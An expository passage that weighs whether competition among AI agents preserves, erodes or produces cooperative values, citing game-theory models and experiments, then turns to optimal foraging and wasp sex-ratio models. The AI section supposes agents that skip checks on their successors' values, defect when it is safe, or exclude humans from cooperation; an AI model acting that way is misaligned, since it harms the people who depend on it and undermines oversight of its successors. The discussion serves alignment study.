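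Of the ways this view can fail, moral limits on means are the most relevant to present-day AI agents. An agent that won't lie, cheat or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. Whether this makes it less competitive depends on how often such strategies succeed, which researchers have started to measure in simulated businesses. A rival with bad aims may have moral limits too, in which case an altruistic agent is at no disadvantage. But in a large market, a single successful rival without those limits is enough to put the altruistic agent at a disadvantage.

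An agent with no absolute rules can face a similar problem if the winning strategy causes harm. Suppose the most productive way to run a company involves great suffering. An altruist that adopts it does the damage now for a chance to do good later, while a paperclip maximizer gives up nothing it cares about. Carlsmith warns against inferring from the success of liberal economies that decent methods will win. That record covers about a century and a small part of the possible ways to organize a society.

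Good agents may also have dependents. An agent that has to protect human beings must use resources that its rival can keep, and its enemies can threaten the people it protects. The loss of resources may not matter for long. Protection that takes 5 units uses 5% of an agent's resources when it has 100 units, but only 0.05% when it has 10,000. The risk of blackmail could grow over time, since a richer agent is a more attractive target.

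Other failures come from how agents make decisions and win support. People may find some values easier to accept than others, whatever their merits, and those values will attract more allies. Agents that reflect less may gain ground by acting sooner, and they might adopt a strategy that involves a lot of suffering and that they would have rejected on reflection. A comment under Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who stops to consider what the probes should do arrives late.

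Wei Dai raised a related objection to Christiano. He argued that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't and can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, so an AI that defers to them may lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that people wouldn't need to understand the strategy. They could ask an AI to get them flexible influence and keep them in control of it, and the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources are useful. This is a good answer for people who ask for the right thing, but Christiano worries that others may hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

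### Passing values on

Carlsmith's list also includes value drift, the gradual change of an agent's values as it learns, copies itself and builds successors. Agents that don't mind this drift can avoid using resources to prevent it. Drift may be the most general failure, because every long-lived competitor has to pass on its values.

Some people expect that holding particular values will eventually put an agent at almost no competitive disadvantage. They argue that a capable agent will notice when acting on its values now would weaken it later. It will instead do what a more competitive agent would have done, and use what it gains to pursue its values once that is safe. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the agent's later self and all its successors will still want what it wants now. Checking this takes time, and an agent that is content for any successor to have power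 can skip the check.

Suppose two agents each need 100 days to build a better version of themselves, and each new version is 20% more productive than the last. The careful agent spends another 10 days checking that the new version shares its values, while the careless agent skips this check. After 1,100 days the careful agent has completed 10 upgrades and the careless agent 11, so the careless agent is 20% more productive. After 3,300 days the lead is 73%. This lead spreads indifference to what successors want, but it doesn't advance the careless agent's original values, since its successors may not share them.

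But competition also favors agents whose successors resemble them, because such agents leave more agents like themselves, almost by definition. So it would probably favor some intermediate amount of checking, and less where there are unclaimed resources to grab. Human history is at least consistent with this. Some countries founded colonies that later broke away and became very influential, and the most powerful societies today are not the ones that police their members' beliefs most strictly.

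The advantage would disappear if checking took almost no effort. That could happen if an AI kept its goals in a separate component that developers could copy unchanged while they improved everything else, but current language models have no such component. Continued competition also would not push every population toward the same values, because agents mostly have to adapt to other agents. Populations with different starting points could settle into different stable arrangements, so what developers train into early agents could still matter much later.

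### How much would locusts win, and how bad would it be?

A commenter on the talk disputes how much locusts could take. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that space conflict favors the defender, and infers that unlimited competition with locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The usual argument is that attacks across space are slow and take a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it with a small part of its resources. This might not hold if the most efficient structures are also the easiest to hit.

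The 20% figure assumes that locusts take nothing if defense is easy and everything if it isn't. But easy defense helps whoever arrives first, and locusts are supposed to be faster. If the two groups expand in separate directions, a 1% advantage in speed gives the locusts only about 3% more volume, but if they set off together for the same galaxies, the locusts reach every one first and can keep it. The locusts' advantage in speed may be small, however, because a probe that already travels close to the speed of light gains almost no speed by burning more fuel. None of this applies to AI agents that compete for customers, because a rival can win customers over at any time.

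Carlsmith also doubts that a world run by locusts would be as empty as people imagine. Locusts would need to build spaceships and outthink rivals, so many of them would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Constant adaptation might also produce something as varied as an ecosystem instead of endless copies of one design. He is less hopeful about beauty, since he doesn't find missiles, for example, very beautiful. He is also less hopeful about love, since agents that cooperate only because it benefits them have no reason to be kind to the weak. An audience member suggested that a fairly mindless blight might win instead, and he conceded that this was possible. He compares a locust world to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He still thinks it is plausible enough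 that such a world would be very bad, so nobody should risk it casually.

### The price of limiting competition

A treaty can't stop an agent that wants competition for its own sake, so Carlsmith's remedy is to keep such agents from arising or growing powerful. That could mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or enforcing limits on reproduction, military power, space settlement and technological progress. He compares this approach to that of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and control, and would have to suppress harmful selection inside their own institutions as well as outside them.

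Limiting competition could turn out worse than the competition itself. Carlsmith lists totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence and a uniform culture that has stopped learning as possible results. He points out that people who argue for more central control usually picture the best version of it but get a different one. A civilization that had restrained itself might also lose to aliens that hadn't, although he suspects none are close enough to meet. He still concludes that the best futures probably require constraining competition a good deal, at least competition from locusts.

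A narrower remedy would ban only locusts and leave everyone else free to compete. Carlsmith agrees that this would help if few value systems cause trouble, but he wants to check the other failures before relying on it. Another questioner said his conclusion sounded like the targeted limits that liberal democracies already put on capitalism. Carlsmith didn't really disagree, and said that the true answer is sometimes boring.

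Targeted limits work best when they restrict conduct. A rule against fraud can protect an honest agent from a dishonest rival without anyone knowing what either ultimately wants. A ban on locusts is much harder to enforce, because if agents with different ends act alike while they compete, a regulator can't tell a locust from an altruist by its behavior. The regulator would have to inspect how developers trained each agent, or find some way to ease the competition and see what the agents do then.

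## The view that values survive competition or are produced by it

Some values may help an agent win, and selection would then spread them. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge responded to *Meditations on Moloch* by arguing that many human values began this way.

His main evidence is humans, whose ancestors went through harsh Malthusian competition and still came to care about friends and fairness. A theory on which such competition destroys all values must therefore be wrong somewhere. Plankton also remain hugely diverse under such competition, so it doesn't make every competitor the same.

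The human case is a single, biased example, though, because only creatures with values can ask where values come from. It shows that competition can produce values that people recognize, but not how often it does. One commenter on the transcript thought evolution could easily have produced tool-using social animals with instincts very unlike human ones.

Millidge explains particular values by their function. Affection leads animals to help each other in trouble, which makes both more likely to survive. Anger makes people punish cheats, which deters cheating. He even defends envy, because it turns people against anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Societies then built on these drives with ideas such as duty, honor and justice, which each generation has to teach the next. Language models learn from the writing people used to teach these ideas, so Millidge expects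 AIs to start with a good grasp of them. But understanding these ideas doesn't guarantee acting on them, since con artists also understand honesty well.

### Does slack protect values?

Bostrom and Alexander treat slack as protection for values that make an agent less competitive, but Millidge thinks it mostly produces drift. When selection stops maintaining a trait, random changes build up, and most of them make the agent less fit without making it better by human standards.

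A simulation of the ultimatum game supports the point about drift. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or refuses it and leaves both with nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated players who inherit the smallest share they will accept. The average minimum stayed near zero under strong selection and rose toward half the money as selection weakened. If payoffs didn't matter, random changes would also leave the average at half, the midpoint of the possible range, so the rise is not by itself evidence of growing fairness.

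Alexander gives another argument for slack in *Studies On Slack* (2020), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argues that perfectly intense competition traps a population at any design that no small change improves. His example, which also opens the SSC Podcast (2020) version, is a planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts that evolve one after another. Each part is useless without the others, and each makes the animal eat 1% more food. If that slows growth by 1%, the number of animals with only the first part halves relative to the rest every 69 generations, and they will probably die out before the other parts appear. Slack could keep them alive until they had a complete eye, which would be a great advantage.

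Cooperation may also need slack. Honesty might benefit an agent only after most agents have started checking reputations, so the first honest agents would need slack to survive until then. Alexander and Millidge could therefore both be right, since slack could let new arrangements form and competition could then keep those that work.

Millidge's argument is also about random change, but changes in AI agents are often deliberate. An agent with spare money can spend it on what it values, and a developer can check each new version for honesty. Random drift is more of a danger over many versions that nobody checks.

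### Six conditions, and whether AIs will meet them

Millidge doesn't expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He gives six conditions for them and doubts that AIs will meet them all.

Bargaining requires agents to have roughly equal power, because otherwise the strongest has no reason to bargain. AI could produce much larger gaps in power than exist between people. But Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other agent and still be weaker than a group of them. For example, if one agent has 30% of all resources and seven others have 10% each, the strongest would lose to a coalition of any four.

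Dealings also have to be positive-sum, so that both sides can gain. People want many different things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade. An AI that wants only paperclips has much less to offer one that wants only staples. Because AIs can last indefinitely, the two might fight over the same metal for a very long time.

Memory and reputation matter because cheating pays best against a partner the cheater will never meet again. Suppose two agents earn $30 each from an honest deal and $10 each if both cheat. An agent that cheats an honest partner earns $50 and leaves the partner with nothing. Once either has cheated, both cheat in every later deal. If each deal has a 90% chance of being followed by another, staying honest earns an expected $300, compared with $140 for cheating from the start. If the chance is only 20%, honesty earns an expected $37.50 and cheating earns $52.50.

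AIs may have an advantage here because they can remember partners for longer than people do. Some evidence also suggests that cooperative strategies can win among language models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) put aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies through simulated selection. When the three types started in equal numbers and made no errors, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Its highest rate for any combination was 70% of 500 runs. The simulation selected among strategies, so the result doesn't show that selection would preserve a model's trained values.

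Agents must be able to communicate well enough to make agreements. Millidge expects AIs to do this far better than people, perhaps by sharing their internal states directly. They might also merge instead of trading, and a theory about separate agents would then no longer apply.

Values also depend on whether agents can defect or deceive each other, and on how they can prevent it. If AIs could read each other's thoughts, they might cooperate almost perfectly. But anger at cheats would then have no purpose, and many other human values could disappear because they would no longer be needed to deal with cheating.

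The last condition is limited computation. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as summaries of a long calculation about what happens to thieves. People follow the rule because they can't redo the calculation every time. An AI that could redo it would not need the rule, and might steal on the rare occasions when it was safe.

### Bargaining with an agent that refuses unfair offers

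Economists study which values survive using a formal method called the indirect evolutionary approach. In its models, agents act on their own preferences, but only their material payoffs determine how many successors they leave. For example, an agent may enjoy refusing an insulting offer, but that enjoyment doesn't increase its number of successors.

Suppose a proposer and a responder bargain over 100 units in an ultimatum game. One type of responder, a refuser, turns down anything below 40, and another, an accepter, takes any positive offer. If the proposer can tell which it faces, it offers the refuser 40 and the accepter 1. The refuser's preference therefore earns it 39 extra units, and it never has to turn down an offer.

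If proposers can't tell which agents will refuse a low offer, they have to make everyone the same offer. An offer of 40 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with 60. An offer of 1 leaves the proposer with 99, but only if the other agent accepts. The low offer is therefore better on average when refusers make up less than about 39% of the population.

| What proposers know | Refuser earns | Accepter earns |
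|---|---|---|
| Each agent's type | 40 | 1 |
| Only that 20% are refusers | 0 | 1 |
| Only that 60% are refusers | 40 | 40 |

Refusers who can't be identified in advance lose out whenever they receive a low offer. While they are common, they deter low offers, but this protects accepters equally, so the refusers' share can drift down until low offers start. A value can therefore benefit its holders when others can see it, but it tends to disappear when it is hidden.

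Güth and Yaari introduced the indirect approach in 1992 with a bargaining model of this kind. According to Noeske (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Reciprocity with Asymmetric Equilibrium Payoffs*, they found that agents who punish unfairness do better than opportunists if others can observe their type. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, doubt that others can observe it in most cases, because every responder has a reason to pretend to be someone who refuses unfair offers.

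They also found an exception in which hidden refusers win. Suppose each of 20 agents offers every other agent 1 unit out of 100. A refuser turns down 19 offers and so gives up 19 units. But agents don't bargain with themselves, so when making its own offers, a refuser meets one more accepter than an accepter does, which earns it an extra 99 units. Refusers come out ahead in any group of fewer than 100 agents. In groups of more than 100, they lose more by refusing than they gain from the extra accepter.

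Huck and Oechssler cite earlier experiments in which 43% of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than 52% of offers below a quarter of the total. In the experiments that Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled, more people set their minimum acceptable offer between 25% and 50% than below 25%. If refusing had always been a disadvantage, people willing to accept almost nothing should be the most common. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that refusing must have brought some benefit, and that a commitment visible to proposers could explain it.

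### When rivals cannot see an agent's values

In 2007 Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya extended the theory to a wide range of two-player games. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable population must behave efficiently, meaning that no other strategy would earn everyone more if they all adopted it. If preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, a stable population behaves as though everyone cared only about material payoffs. Other preferences can then survive only if they don't change what agents do.

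They also found that some inefficient behavior stops being stable if agents see a rival's preferences perfectly, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, proved that an almost uninformative signal doesn't have this effect, however often agents receive it. This suggests that, for AI agents, a rare but thorough inspection of a rival's training could matter more than constant assurances that the rival is honest.

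Moral preferences can survive unseen if agents don't meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, which appeared in its final form in 2013, define a type of agent that gives some weight to its own payoff and some to what it would earn if the other agent acted as it does:

utility = (1 − *κ*) × own payoff + *κ* × payoff if both act alike

The weight *κ* is the agent's degree of morality, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that always does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull proved that evolution favors the *κ* that equals the index of assortativity. When one of two types is very rare, this index is the chance that an agent of one type meets its own type, minus the chance that an agent of the other type meets that same type. Under random matching the index is zero, so selfishness is stable, as in the earlier result.

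Suppose two agents earn 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. With an index of 0.25 or less, the favored agents never cooperate. At 0.5 they cooperate two-thirds of the time, and at 0.67 or above they always do.

Alger and Weibull expect positive assortativity whenever two agents may have inherited their preferences from a common ancestor. Copies of one AI model fit that description, so a company whose agents deal mostly with each other could sustain moral preferences that outsiders can't see. But being common isn't enough for a model, because its rivals would then meet its copies as often as those copies meet each other.

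Developers can already train preferences like these into a model. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to be selfish and another to follow Alger and Weibull's moral formula. The versions then set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, under a prompt that stressed competition. The selfish version charged the standard competitive price, and the moral version charged much less. Training affected how the models behaved under competition, but the experiment didn't test which version would survive.

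### Visible kindness can be a disadvantage

The refuser in the bargaining example benefits from being visible because it can withhold something its rival wants, which an agent that always cooperates can't do. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose an AI to act for them, either a "moral" AI that can only cooperate or an unconstrained one. Some are selfish, and others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. The moral AI helps the cooperative people because it makes their intentions credible to each other, but it also shows selfish people whom they can exploit.

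For example, suppose two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. If half the people are selfish and the other half use the moral AI, the moral AI's users average 1.5 and the selfish people average 3. Cooperative people become rarer over time, until nobody wants the moral AI. In this model, it is the users' values that change, not the AI's. Ao and Wu find that the disadvantage can disappear if people are free to refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI, though some outcomes still favor the selfish.

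*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) found a similar difference between giving and withholding in simulations that added AI players to human populations playing the ultimatum game. Enough AI players receiving offers could spread fairness among the humans even under strong selection. AI players that only made offers had no effect on fairness once selection was strong.

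### Cooperation need not include the weak

Hendrycks and Carlsmith both doubt that cooperation among AIs would extend to the weak. A commenter on Millidge's talk expected AIs to form coalitions and build trust, but not necessarily to include people. Another commenter pointed to how humans, who cooperate well with each other, have treated other animals. This doubt is the most serious objection to the hope that competition will keep AI agents kind to humans.

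*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a farming economy in which AI agents grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and divide the beer between human consumption and expanding their farms. Giving beer to humans slows an agent's growth and does nothing for other agents. Agents that simply shared with humans soon lost out to selfish ones.

Sharing lasted longer when agents could read each other's principles and refused to trade with those that didn't share. Suppose these enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, while selfish agents keep everything. If 80% of agents are enforcers, each can trade 80% of the time and invests half of what it makes, an average of 0.4 units per round. A selfish agent finds a willing partner only 20% of the time and invests 0.2. If only 60% are enforcers, an enforcer invests 0.3 and a selfish agent 0.4, so the selfish agents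 grow faster. Enforcers must make up more than two-thirds of the population to grow faster than selfish agents.

Chassang therefore suggests a more pragmatic rule, under which agents share and exclude others only while they hold a large enough majority. In the simulation, this rule preserved sharing for longer than the others he tried. So competition can support generosity toward the weak, but only if stronger agents make such generosity a condition of trade, and competition itself gives them no reason to start doing so.

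### Agents that calculate

Another commenter objected that useful cooperation isn't the same as friendship, because people drop useful habits easily. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched after a little thought when someone suggested a better one. An agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful could abandon an ally just as quickly, and it would need only a modest ability to notice exceptions, not superhuman intelligence. On this account, Millidge's condition of limited computation may already be failing.

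The formal theory has a related weakness, which DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Its models usually restrict the strategies agents can use, and without that restriction, concern for others may no longer be stable. They argue that it can become stable again if complicated strategies put agents at a disadvantage and agents face many different situations, because one general preference is simpler than a separate rule for each. This supports Millidge's condition, but it also means that more abundant computation could reduce that disadvantage and weaken the values that depend on it.

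In his replies, Millidge accepted much of this. He said that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but doesn't always. He also agreed that cooperation among AIs might exclude humans and might not involve fixed values at all. His remaining claim is that competition can produce goodness under the right conditions, which is much easier to defend than a general forecast.

### What this view predicts

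If competition can reward values, it should matter whether rivals can see them. An experimenter could test this by setting up two markets with equally scarce resources and letting agents inspect each other's training in only one. If Millidge's argument and the theory of evolving preferences are right, a model trained to refuse unfair deals should get better offers and gain market share where agents can inspect its training, but not where they can't. If competition overrides values, that model should lose share in both markets. If agents can copy any winning strategy, a selfish model should match that model's conduct and do equally well in both.

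The view also predicts that some values will last longer than others in the same agent. Honesty toward regular suppliers should outlast honesty toward one-time customers, and both should outlast kindness to people with nothing to trade. More slack would not necessarily preserve these values. If Millidge is right about drift, values that competition had maintained could slowly decay once resources became plentiful, even though no agent gained by giving them up.

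## Where optimality models predicted animal behavior

Ecologists have used optimality models to predict animal behavior since 1966. In the best cases, they measured the available food or mates, calculated the optimal behavior, and found that animals did nearly that. Many of these cases come from optimal foraging theory, which models how animals search for food. One of its oldest problems is when an animal should leave a place where food is running out.

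### When to leave a patch

*Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) uses the example of a hummingbird, which gets nectar quickly from a fresh flower and more slowly as the flower empties. The bird spends most of its day flying if it leaves each flower too early, or at nearly empty flowers if it leaves too late.

The ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the best compromise in 1973, and it became known as the marginal value theorem. Let *g*(*t*) be the energy a bird has gained after *t* seconds in a patch of food, and let *T* be the time it takes to travel to the next patch. Each round of traveling and feeding lasts *T* + *t* seconds, so the bird's overall rate of gain is

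*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) ÷ (*T* + *t*)

This rate is the model's currency. Staying another second in the patch raises *R* if the bird gains energy faster than *R* during that second, and lowers *R* if it gains energy more slowly. The bird should therefore leave when its rate of gain in the patch, *g*′(*t*), has fallen to the highest *R* it can achieve with travel included.

A forecast in seconds requires a particular gain curve. Suppose *g*(*t*) = *G* × *t* ÷ (*t* + *h*), where *G* is all the energy in the patch and *h* is the time it takes to collect half of it. With *G* at 100 units and *h* at 4 seconds, the bird collects 50 units in the first 4 seconds but only about 17 in the next 4. Substituting this curve into the formula for *R* and rearranging gives

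*R*(*t*) = *G* ÷ (*t* + *hT*/*t* + *h* + *T*)

Only *t* and *hT*/*t* depend on how long the bird stays. Their product is always *hT*, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The best stay is therefore √(*hT*).

If travel takes 9 seconds, the best stay is √36, or 6 seconds. The bird collects 60 units every 15 seconds, an average of 4 per second, and at the end of its stay the patch is also yielding 4 per second. If travel takes 36 seconds, the best stay is 12 seconds and the average falls to about 1.6 units per second. An observer who has measured *h* and *T* can make this forecast without knowing how the bird decides.

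The amount of food in each patch, *G*, has no effect on the best stay, because doubling it in every patch doubles *R* for every possible stay. With this gain curve, Pyke's claim that foragers should spend less time per patch in a richer habitat is true only if they also need less time to collect half of a patch's food. If the bird needed 1 second instead of 4, its best stay would fall from 6 seconds to 3.

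With 9 seconds of travel, a bird that stays for 5 or 7 seconds instead of the optimal 6 loses less than 1% of its intake, while one that stays for 3 or 12 seconds loses about 11%. Selection would act only weakly against the smaller errors, so it is much safer to forecast that birds will stay longer when travel takes longer than to forecast the length of a stay to the nearest second.

### Tests of the patch model

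In the 1970s, researchers at Oxford University tested these predictions on birds in aviaries with artificial food patches. Richard Cowie's 1977 experiment used great tits, which are small European songbirds, and varied the travel time between patches. Pyke reports that the birds stayed longer in each patch when travel took longer, as predicted. The average stays also agreed well with the predictions once the calculation allowed for the difference between the energy birds use in flying and in searching a patch.

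If each second of flight uses 2 units more energy than a second of searching, that adjustment raises the best stay in the example above from 6 seconds to about 7.8. To make the forecast, Cowie therefore needed a fact about the bird's body as well as facts about the aviary, but nothing about the bird's psychology.

Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that the effect of travel time held practically everywhere researchers had looked. He knew of only two exceptions. In one study travel time made no difference, and in another the effect persisted when it should have disappeared. He suggests the effect of travel time may be the most general finding from the modeling of animal behavior that began in the late 1960s. But any animal that tends to prefer more food in less time would show the same trend, so the finding doesn't establish that animals maximize this exact currency.

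Researchers can sometimes tell from the observed numbers which currency an animal is maximizing. *The Loading Effect in Central Place Foraging Wheatears (Oenanthe oenanthe L.)* examined songbirds carrying food to their nestlings. The parents might have been maximizing the food they delivered per second or per unit of energy they used. Suppose the patch numbers above also describe a wheatear, and flying uses four times as much energy per second as collecting food. With 9 seconds of travel, a bird that maximizes delivery per second should collect for 6 seconds and carry 60 units. A bird that maximizes delivery per unit of energy should behave as if the travel time were four times longer, collecting for 12 seconds and carrying 75 units.

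The real loads did not differ significantly from the forecast based on delivery per second, but in every case they were significantly smaller than the forecast based on energy efficiency. A likely reason is that faster delivery helps nestlings grow, even if it is hard work for the parents. To choose between these forecasts, an observer who had measured the distance to the nest and the supply of insects would also have needed to know what the birds were trying to achieve, or to guess it and check.

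### Which prey to take

Charnov and others also modeled which food an animal should accept when it meets several types, one item at a time. Suppose a good item gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, and a poor item gives 4 units and also takes 5 seconds. The model ranks them by profitability, meaning energy divided by handling time, which is 2 units per second for good items and 0.8 for poor ones. The animal should always take a good item. It should take a poor item only if eating it yields more per second than ignoring it and looking for a good one:

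*E*₂ ÷ *H*₂ > *E*₁ ÷ (*S*₁ + *H*₁)

Here *E* is energy, *H* is handling time and *S*₁ is the average search time between good items. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for good and poor items.

If the animal finds a good item after every 20 seconds of searching, a diet of good items alone yields 10 units every 25 seconds, or 0.4 per second. Eating a poor item yields 0.8 per second, so the animal should eat those too. If it finds a good item after every 5 seconds, good items alone yield 1 unit per second, and stopping for a poor one would lower its average. The animal should eat poor items only when finding a good one takes more than 7.5 seconds.

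The formula doesn't include how common the poor items are, although most people would expect an animal to eat more of a food when there is more of it. An animal that meets a poor item only has to decide how to use the next 5 seconds, and the number of similar items nearby doesn't change what else it could do with that time. Even an endless supply of poor items would yield at most 0.8 units per second.

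Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested an optimality model of prey choice with five captive great tits. A moving belt carried past the birds profitable and unprofitable prey, both made from mealworms, so the researchers could control how often each type appeared. The birds took either type when both were rare. Once profitable prey became common enough, they ignored the unprofitable prey, however often it passed.

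The model predicts that a bird will switch in a single step from taking every poor item to taking none, but the birds changed more gradually. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling poor prey to find out what was available. The basic model doesn't account for such sampling because it assumes that the animal already knows how common and how profitable each type of prey is.

A repeat of the experiment gave weaker support. Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003, *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*) presented the two types of prey in random order, so that birds couldn't anticipate the next item, and used four encounter rates. The birds ate the better prey in 95% of cases, but the results for the poorer prey were mixed. Krebs said in an interview (Sridhar, 2017, *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*) that he had no reason to doubt the original results, but acknowledged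 that other researchers had corrected the theory and that Berec and colleagues had not fully replicated the findings.

Stephens finds that the preference for profitable prey is almost as widespread across other species as the effect of travel time. Before these models, ecologists were still arguing about whether animals were selective at all, although some critics call the preference trivially obvious. The prediction about the abundance of poor prey has a mixed record, though Stephens thinks it does fairly well in the better studies. It is the more informative of the two predictions because someone relying on common sense would probably have got it wrong.

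### How long dung flies mate

The same reasoning works for resources other than food. Male yellow dung flies gather at fresh cattle dung, where females lay their eggs. A male mates with a female, then guards her while she lays. Most females arrive carrying sperm from earlier matings, and a longer mating lets the male displace more of it. Each extra minute adds less than the one before. The female is like a patch of food, and the time he needs to find and guard the next female is like the travel time between patches.

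The biologist Geoff Parker began studying these flies in the 1960s. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* (2021), he recalls that he had no genetic markers to show which male had fathered which eggs, so he irradiated some males to stop the eggs they fertilized from hatching. He could then count the unhatched eggs to work out how much each male had gained from a mating of a given length. On average, the last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay. The currency was eggs fertilized per minute of reproductive activity, which averaged 0.23 per male in the population Parker studied.

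Parker's first calculation accounted for other males' behavior and gave a range of mating times that included the observed one. A later calculation using the marginal value theorem predicted 42 minutes (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020, *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*). The flies mated for about 36 minutes, so the prediction was about 17% too long. That is impressive for a model whose main inputs were a curve from interrupted matings and the time males spent searching and guarding in the field.

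The model also explains differences between males. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and hold on to a female, both of which make a longer mating worthwhile. They do mate for longer, but an early version of the model predicted far too long a time for the very smallest. That version assumed that a male's sperm pushed rivals' sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Radioactive labeling showed that the male leaves his sperm in a separate chamber, and the female's ducts then move it into storage.

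A simulation that included this step came close to the observed times for males of all natural sizes. Simmons (2026), in *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa*, likewise concludes that treating females as active made the predictions much better. The revision rested on separate evidence about anatomy, so it was not just a way of forcing the failed model to fit. The original forecast was wrong for the smallest males because one of the model's constraints was wrong, and the revision kept the same currency.

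That currency can also explain why males guard. Guarding takes about 16 minutes that a male could use to look for another female. But when many males are searching, one of them is likely to find an unguarded female quickly and displace the first male's sperm. Simmons and colleagues report that as the number of searching males grew, the fertilization rate of a male who skipped guarding would fall much faster than that of a male who guarded.

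### Sex ratios in wasps

Optimality models had their strongest quantitative success in predicting how many sons and daughters a mother has. In most species, natural selection favors roughly equal investment in each. In 1967, the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton described an exception he called local mate competition, in which a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, their offspring mate there, and only the daughters leave. Extra sons are largely wasted because they compete with their brothers for the same females.

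Suppose *n* mothers share a patch and lay equal numbers of eggs. One makes a fraction *x* of her eggs sons, while each of the others uses a fraction *y*. Her success per egg is

*W* = (1 − *x*) + [*x* ÷ (*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*)] × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)]

The term 1 − *x* counts her daughters. The rest is her sons' share of all the sons in the patch, multiplied by the number of daughters available for them to mate with. Hamilton looked for an "unbeatable" ratio, one that no mother can improve on when all the others use it. The solution is

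fraction of sons = (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*

Two mothers should each have 25% sons, and five should each have 40%. As the number of mothers, *n*, grows, the predicted share of sons approaches 50%. For a single mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

If two mothers share a patch and each lays 100 eggs, half of them sons, each has 50 daughters and her sons get 50 matings, for a total of 100. A mother who switches to 25 sons has 75 daughters and her sons get a third of the 125 matings, so her total rises to about 117. If both have 25 sons, each mother's total is 150, and one who changes to 20 or 30 sons drops to about 149. Each mother's best choice depends on what her rival does, but the predicted sex ratio still follows from the number of mothers in the patch.

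Fig wasps suit the theory unusually well. One or a few females, called foundresses, enter a fig and lay their eggs inside. Their sons mate within the fig, and the mated daughters fly off to new figs. Foundresses of many species die inside, so researchers can count the bodies to find *n*. A mother can also control the sex of each egg, since fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons.

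With this way of determining sex, inbreeding makes wasp mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, so it favors even more daughters. Correcting for this means multiplying Hamilton's fraction by (1 + *F*) ÷ (1 + 2*F*), where *F* measures inbreeding from 0 to 1. The biologist Edward Allen Herre's method gives an *F* of about 0.2 for a species that typically has two foundresses per fig. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* reports typical observed ratios, which can be compared with the forecasts.

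| Foundresses in the fig | Hamilton's formula | Corrected, *F* = 0.2 | Typical fig wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just enough sons | just enough sons | 10% sons |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 32% | 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 43% | about 50% |

The typical figures make the predictions look more accurate than a closer comparison does. In *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) assembled 36 data sets on 25 species and calculated the expected share of sons for each species. As predicted, the share nearly always rose when more foundresses shared a fig; it fell in only 2 of the 33 data sets that included figs with two foundresses. But it usually rose less than predicted, leaving too many daughters in figs with several foundresses. This comparison deserves more weight than the rounded figures because it uses a separate forecast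 for each species.

The parasitoid wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs on fly pupae, which its young eat. A second female sometimes adds eggs to a pupa that another has already used. Suppose the first brood has 10 sons and 90 daughters, and the second female adds 10 eggs. If all 10 are sons, they can expect half the matings with the first brood's daughters, or 45. If all 10 are daughters, she gets only 10 mated daughters. She should therefore lay mostly sons when she adds few eggs, and a smaller share of sons as her clutch grows. John Werren found this pattern when he experimented with the wasps in 1980.

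### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Herre (1987), in *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, used thirteen species of fig wasp to examine when the theory is most accurate. Sex ratios in broods with one or two foundresses agreed qualitatively with its predictions. A species came closer to the predicted ratio in situations it met often than in those it met rarely. A wasp whose figs nearly always contain one foundress may therefore match the prediction well when alone but poorly when sharing a fig with many others.

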